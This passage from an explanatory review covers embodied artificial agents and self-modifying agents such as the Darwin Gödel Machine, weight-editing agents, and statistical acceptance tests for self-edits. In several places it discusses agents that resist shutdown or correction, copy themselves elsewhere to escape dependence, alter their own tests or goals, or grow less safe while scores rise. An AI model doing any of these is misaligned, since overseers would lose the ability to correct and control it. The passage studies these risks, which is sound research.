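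Beaulieu and Kriegman reserve "embodied" for systems that help make and maintain their own bodies and help decide what they can sense and do. Being fragile isn't enough, since a soufflé can collapse without doing anything to prevent it. Ordinary robots don't qualify because engineers have fixed what counts as an input and an action. Even a program that can alter some of its own constraints usually can't change which ones it may alter. A program that did meet these criteria might therefore be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

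Their main example is the work of the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who grew metal circuits in a chemical solution in the 1950s. He supplied current for further growth only to circuits whose output responded to sound. Pask did not design any component to detect vibration, but circuits that did so grew and persisted, and in effect served as an ear.

This kind of embodiment makes an agent less stable in most of the ways designers care about. The circuits acquired a new sense because arbitrary physical influences could change them, and Beaulieu and Kriegman acknowledge that such influences may also leave a machine unable to work. An agent that can redefine its inputs and functions may also redefine its goal.

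They would control such machines from outside, by supplying the means of survival only while a machine satisfies its users. Pask could do this because his circuits had no other source of current. A more capable agent that needed energy would have a reason to find another supply, or to stop people from cutting this one off. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* acknowledges that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argues that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. It also argues that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people, but it cites no test of either claim.

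### Simulated bodies

If vulnerability does stabilise an agent, the body may not have to be physical, because the stability would come from depending on something that can fail, and a programmer can write that dependence into a program. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* proposes to test its ideas in simulations where sensors become less precise as energy runs low, motors wear out, memories decay and damage alters the policy directly. It also grants that ordinary simulated learning agents are slightly embodied, because rewards from the environment change their policies.

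An agent with a simulated body would never need to recharge if it could edit the simulator's code and set its energy to the maximum. A robot can't refill a real battery this way, so its physical dependence is harder to remove, although it could copy its program to a data centre and stop depending on that particular body. The stability would then come from whatever prevents the copying, such as a restriction on network access, which designers could also impose on a disembodied agent.

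### From survival to other goals

Even a perfectly stable drive to survive would not determine most of a robot's other goals. A robot can maintain itself equally well while making paperclips or staples, so the drive gives it no reason to keep making paperclips. If making one of the two brings in more energy, the drive favours that one, whatever the designers wanted.

An agent's survival and its concern for others can also conflict. Suppose a care robot has 10 units of energy, needs 8 to reach its charger, and would use 3 to help a patient who has fallen. If survival comes first, the robot leaves the patient on the floor. If the patient comes first, the robot's concern for the patient doesn't depend on its own survival, so something else must keep that concern stable. Designers could make the robot's survival depend on the patient's, but they or some outside process would have to maintain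 that connection.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance should mean for an artificial agent, but suggest it could mean maintaining the agent's battery, hardware or learned competence. A designer could also include the agent's goal. Changing the goal would then count as failing to survive, so a drive to survive would protect it by definition. A designer can define survival this way even for an agent with no body.

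## Agents that rewrite themselves and test the result, from 2025

When an agent rewrites itself, someone or something has to decide which changes to keep. Since 2025, researchers have built agents that use an acceptance test for this, which a proposed change must pass before the agent keeps it.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that it is usually impossible in practice to prove whether a change to an AI system will help. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. Their program therefore drops the original Gödel machine's requirement for a proof and tests each change instead.

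### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The program improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, such as its instructions, tools and working procedure. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, a typical round goes as follows:

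1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's record on a task it failed, including the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to 200 in total.

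Any child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The score matters later, when the program picks the next parent with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is the agent's score and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. One that scores 20% and has no children gets about 0.047, so the program is about half as likely to pick it.

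Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better one later. This happened twice in the main run, at rounds 4 and 56. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that the later gain would outweigh it.

The program can't change the language model's weights, the benchmark, how the archive is maintained, or the rule for picking parents.

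### Results

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in its test set, up from 20.0% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the program on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and compared the program with three simpler versions.

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
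| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from the 50 tasks that the program used to compare agents. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably no easier than the rest. The drop more likely comes from choosing the best of many noisy scores.

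The program learned to edit chosen lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. Some of the improvements still helped when the language model was changed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model in the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, while the first agent with the same model scored 19.0%. But with two other models, the best Polyglot agent beat the first one by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

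### Do failures direct the edits?

Each proposal usually starts from a failed task, so the program appears to learn from its mistakes. Rong He (2026) used the public logs to test this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*. The program picks the failed task at random from the parent's failures, so if the choice of task doesn't affect the edit, the child should fix that task about as often as the parent's other failures.

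Over 145 edits, the children repaired the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other failures 11.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference is −8.2 to +2.0 points, so the logs contain no evidence of targeted repair. This comparison had a 96% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage but could have missed a small one.

The feedback may still have been useful. The instructions asked for a general improvement, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failed task. Three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines. A change like that might help equally with every failure.

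In some SWE-bench rounds, the program edited itself to meet a goal that its designers had named in advance, such as "solve context length". These edits raised the score by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits based on the program's own diagnosis of a failure. Both gains were small, and diagnosing the failure brought no visible advantage.

Selection may explain how the best score still rose by 30 points. A typical edit in the main run repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6, but the results varied widely. Rong He simulated edits with the same spread and an average effect of zero, using the program's rules for picking parents. The median best score in the simulation was 51%, close to the real 50%. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it shows that selection could have produced the rise but doesn't rule out other causes.

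Self-editing did help in one respect, as about 51% of the children in the full program could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that higher-scoring agents made better edits, but Rong He found no sign of this. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), relies less on this assumption because it guides its search using a measure of all an agent's descendants.

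Feedback can also direct edits when small language models revise their own instructions. One model's rate of repairing a target failure was 20 points higher when it saw that failure than when it saw another of the same kind. Repairing the target failure still didn't reliably improve accuracy on new questions.

### One kept edit in four nights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, let a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, change its own weights. The model carries out household tasks in a text game, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Fan and colleagues call it embodied because it acts in a simulated household, but it isn't embodied in the sense used here because it has no body to maintain.

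The agent works during the day and edits itself at night. Each night begins with a record of 128 practice tasks. The agent can then write code that changes its weights, and has up to 20 rounds to inspect its internal activity or test an edit. A test runs the edited and unedited versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. If the agent wants to keep an edit, it can ask once for confirmation on 256 tasks that it couldn't use earlier that night. It then decides whether to keep or withdraw the edit.

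On the second night, the agent noticed that 1,366 of its 4,418 steps had produced no action. In each case it had reasoned until it reached the limit of 512 tokens. It compared its internal activity during short replies and cut-off replies, and took the difference as a direction, u. Edits to two late layers had no clear effect. An edit to an earlier layer seemed to make replies longer, so the agent reversed its sign and made it stronger. The final edit changed one of the network's 1,184 tensors, or blocks of weights:

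W → W + 10uuᵀW

This multiplies the component of the layer's output along u by eleven and leaves the rest unchanged. Five of the 13 tests that night clearly favoured the agent's edits, and none clearly counted against them.

| Night | Test rounds used | Confirmation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | None | Withdrew |
| 2 | 15 | 6.3 points fewer wasted steps, 3.9 points more tasks completed | Kept the edit |
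| 3 | 19 | None | Withdrew |
| 4 | 18 | No gain | Withdrew |

On the fourth night, the agent succeeded at more tasks in its own tests with an edit, though the gain never exceeded two standard errors. It did no better on the reserved tasks. The agent concluded that it had fitted the edit to its practice tasks, and withdrew it.

The agent ran 63 paired tests over the four nights. Even if none of its edits had any effect, one or two tests would be expected to favour an edit by more than two standard errors by chance. Retesting those edits on unused tasks catches most of these flukes.

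The kept edit raised the completion rate from 41.6% to 45.2% on separate tasks that weren't used on any night, with a 95% interval for the gain of 1.9 to 5.2 points. This is good evidence that the edit helped. Fan and colleagues also claim "multi-round, stable, continual self-improvement", but the agent didn't change on three of the four nights. The experiment shows that the agent could keep one improvement and reject bad edits, but not that its improvements build on one another.

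The confirmation also protects only weakly against small losses. The agent was told to keep an edit if it clearly reduced the chosen fault and the completion rate was "not clearly lower". The standard error for completion was 2.1 points, so if "clearly lower" means lower by more than two standard errors, an edit that reduced the true completion rate by 2 points would pass that part of the test about 85% of the time.

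Smaller models did worse. A 4-billion-parameter version ran 15 tests, which showed that its edit did harm, and withdrew the edit. A 9-billion-parameter version ran no tests, and its edit failed the system's final confirmation test.

### How many trials it takes to compare two versions

Small improvements take many trials to detect. Suppose the old version of an agent succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 62%. A researcher wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (80% power). With independent runs, each version needs

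n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. The middle bracket is the sum of the variances of a single run of each version. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gain of 1 point instead of 2 takes about four times as many runs. With only 60 independent runs per version, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points.

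Pairing reduces the number by giving both versions the same tasks. If a task is so easy that both succeed, or so hard that both fail, it adds no noise to the comparison. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the new version succeeds, and c the share in which only the old one does. The number of pairs needed is about

n ≈ 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

| Share of pairs with different results | Pairs needed to detect a 2-point gain |
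|---|---|
| 47.6% (the two results are unrelated) | 9,300 |
| 27.4% | 5,400 |
| 5% | 970 |

The middle row uses the rate Fan and colleagues measured. In 15.5% of their pairs only the edited agent succeeded, and in 11.9% only the unedited one did. Even on the same task with the same seed, the two agents often diverged after their first different reply. Pairing therefore saves a great deal when an edit leaves most of the agent's behaviour unchanged, and less when it changes its replies throughout.

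A test needs many different tasks to predict success on new ones. Running a few tasks thousands of times isn't enough. Fan and colleagues therefore treated each task, not each run, as the unit in their statistics.

A more precise measure also helps. The agent could detect a fall in wasted steps far more easily than a rise in completed tasks, because every task contains dozens of steps. But an agent may improve the precise measure without improving what its designers care about.

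### When a change is worth adopting

An edit that fixes some failures may break tasks the agent used to do well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculated how large the gain must be to outweigh such losses. A harness is everything around a fixed language model that an agent can edit, such as its prompts, code and tools.

Let Z be the agent's current failure rate. The edit changes the average reward over all tasks by

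L + (1 − Z)R

Here L is the contribution from tasks the agent currently fails, and R is the average change on tasks it currently does well. (A task can belong partly to both groups if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.) Suppose that L is at least λ, and that the average size of the changes on successful tasks, up or down, is at most δ. In the worst case all those changes are losses, so the edit is sure to help if

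λ > (1 − Z)δ

If the agent fails 40% of the time and δ is 5 points, λ must exceed 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, which requires an average gain of more than 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 points on the failures. If the agent fails only 10% of the time, the required gain on failures rises above 45 points. It therefore becomes harder to show that an edit is worth the risk as the agent improves.

An agent can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues' acceptance rule sets one threshold for the gain on failures and another for changes elsewhere, and allows for error in each estimate. In the 40% example, if every estimate could be off by 1 point, the measured gain L would have to exceed about 4.7 points instead of 3.

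If the error bounds hold at every step, each adopted edit improves the agent by at least a known amount, and these gains add up. The guarantee requires new comparison data after each adoption, because the next edit must be compared with the updated agent.

The rule also can't approve edits once an agent's average reward is high enough, because it counts the whole of δ as a possible loss. For an agent that fails 10% of the time, with δ at 5 points, this limit is an average reward of 95.5%, or somewhat less after allowing for error. A second rule can approve edits beyond this limit because it measures each edit's actual losses.

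An acceptance rule can only approve edits that the agent proposes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a good edit, 50 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first edit is accepted because it raises the immediate reward, but it reduces the chance of producing another good edit to zero.

### Testing as often as the agent likes

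Ordinary statistical tests assume the researcher decides beforehand when to look at the results. An agent that keeps checking until a change looks good breaks this assumption. If it checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first result significant at 5%, its chance of finding a difference where none exists is about 19%.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that uses tests designed for repeated checking. Each test works like a series of bets by a gambler who starts with $1. For each pair of runs in which only one version succeeds, the gambler stakes part of the money, at even odds, on the new version. If the new version is no better, the gambler can't expect to make money, and Ville's inequality implies that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check after every pair and accept the edit as soon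 as the gambler has $20.

The gambler's money is an e-value. Rong He used an e-value to look for targeted repairs in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs. It ended at 0.15, far below the threshold of 20.

If the new version won as often as Fan and colleagues' edited agent did, a gambler who staked 13% each time would typically need about 350 deciding pairs, or 1,260 pairs in all. The agent wouldn't know beforehand that 13% was the best stake, so it would probably need more.

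Testing more edits raises the chance that one will pass by luck, so the agent has an error budget for its whole life. Suppose the budget is 5% and each edit may use half of what is left. The first edit gets 2.5% and has to reach $40, while the tenth gets about 0.005% and has to reach about $20,000. The Statistical Gödel Machine, whose method this agent builds on, shrinks each edit's share more slowly. Every accepted edit has a certificate that records the evidence for it against the budget.

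The experiments are too small to show whether the whole system works well. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, with one run per version, its methods raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Neither gain alone would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided paired test, even if the agent still solved every task it had solved before.

The certificates also rest on theorems that assume the agent doesn't influence the data, but a self-modifying agent changes the tasks it meets and sometimes the tests it takes. The paper treats these cases as open conjectures, because a guarantee may still hold when its assumptions fail, but nobody has proved that it does.

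### Why an old version may not come back

If a bad edit passes every test, the designers can try to restore the earlier version. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) explains why this may come too late. It divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later training in how to behave, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights.

A change in one layer can spread to others. An agent that describes itself as decisive may store different memories, and may later train on records of its decisive behaviour. Restoring the old description won't remove those memories or undo that training. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem, and recommends that people review an agent as often as its deepest changing layer requires. The written description may change most often, but it is easier to interpret and restore than memories or weights.

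Tallam tested this on GPT-4.1 mini with five tasks, including deciding whether to release a security fix on incomplete data. A second model scored how strongly each answer showed a concise, decisive style.

| Condition | Score for decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original self-description, no memories | 2.0 |
| Edited self-description, no memories | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description, with memories | 7.0 |
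| Original self-description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

By this measure, 68% of the change remained after the restoration [(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0)]. The agent's answers also matched its restored description poorly.

Tallam calls the experiment a narrow proof of concept, and the cause of its result is uncertain. The agent formed its memories while users kept rewarding speed and confidence. None of the four conditions gave the agent the same conversations with its original description, so the users' preferences might have produced much of the effect without any self-modification.

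Restoring every layer at once would avoid the ratchet problem. This is fairly easy in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its archive keeps the code of earlier agents and the model's weights never change. An engineer could also reverse the second night's edit in Fan and colleagues' agent exactly, by dividing the same component by eleven. But if later edits worked well only in combination with that one, removing it alone would create an untested version.

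### The criterion that stays fixed

None of these experiments lets an agent replace the final standard for judging its own changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure that produces their modifications. In Koch's terms, this changes the mechanism but can leave the criterion the same. Cai and colleagues keep the reward and the failure detector fixed throughout. After the first night of their experiment, Fan and colleagues, not the agent, changed the rules to require that short comparisons cover at least 64 tasks per version.

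The agent with anytime-valid certificates comes a little closer, because it writes some of its own tests. It uses the description of each software problem to write tests that should detect the fault, and a fixed rule admits only those that fail on the unrepaired code. A separate set of tests, which never guides the search, measures the final result, so the agent can choose how to look for a fault but can't change what counts as a repair.

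Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, repeated edits could make an agent less safe while its score rises. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour, but the program selected agents for their coding performance, not for keeping any safeguard.

If an agent changes its criterion for success, larger tests wouldn't show whether the new criterion is better. Suppose one version of an agent aims to complete as many tasks as possible, and another aims to complete as many as it can without asking its user for help. The first completes 62% of tasks, 40% of them unaided. The second completes 60%, 55% of them unaided. Each version is better by its own standard. More runs would make these percentages more precise, but the designers would still have to choose which standard to use.
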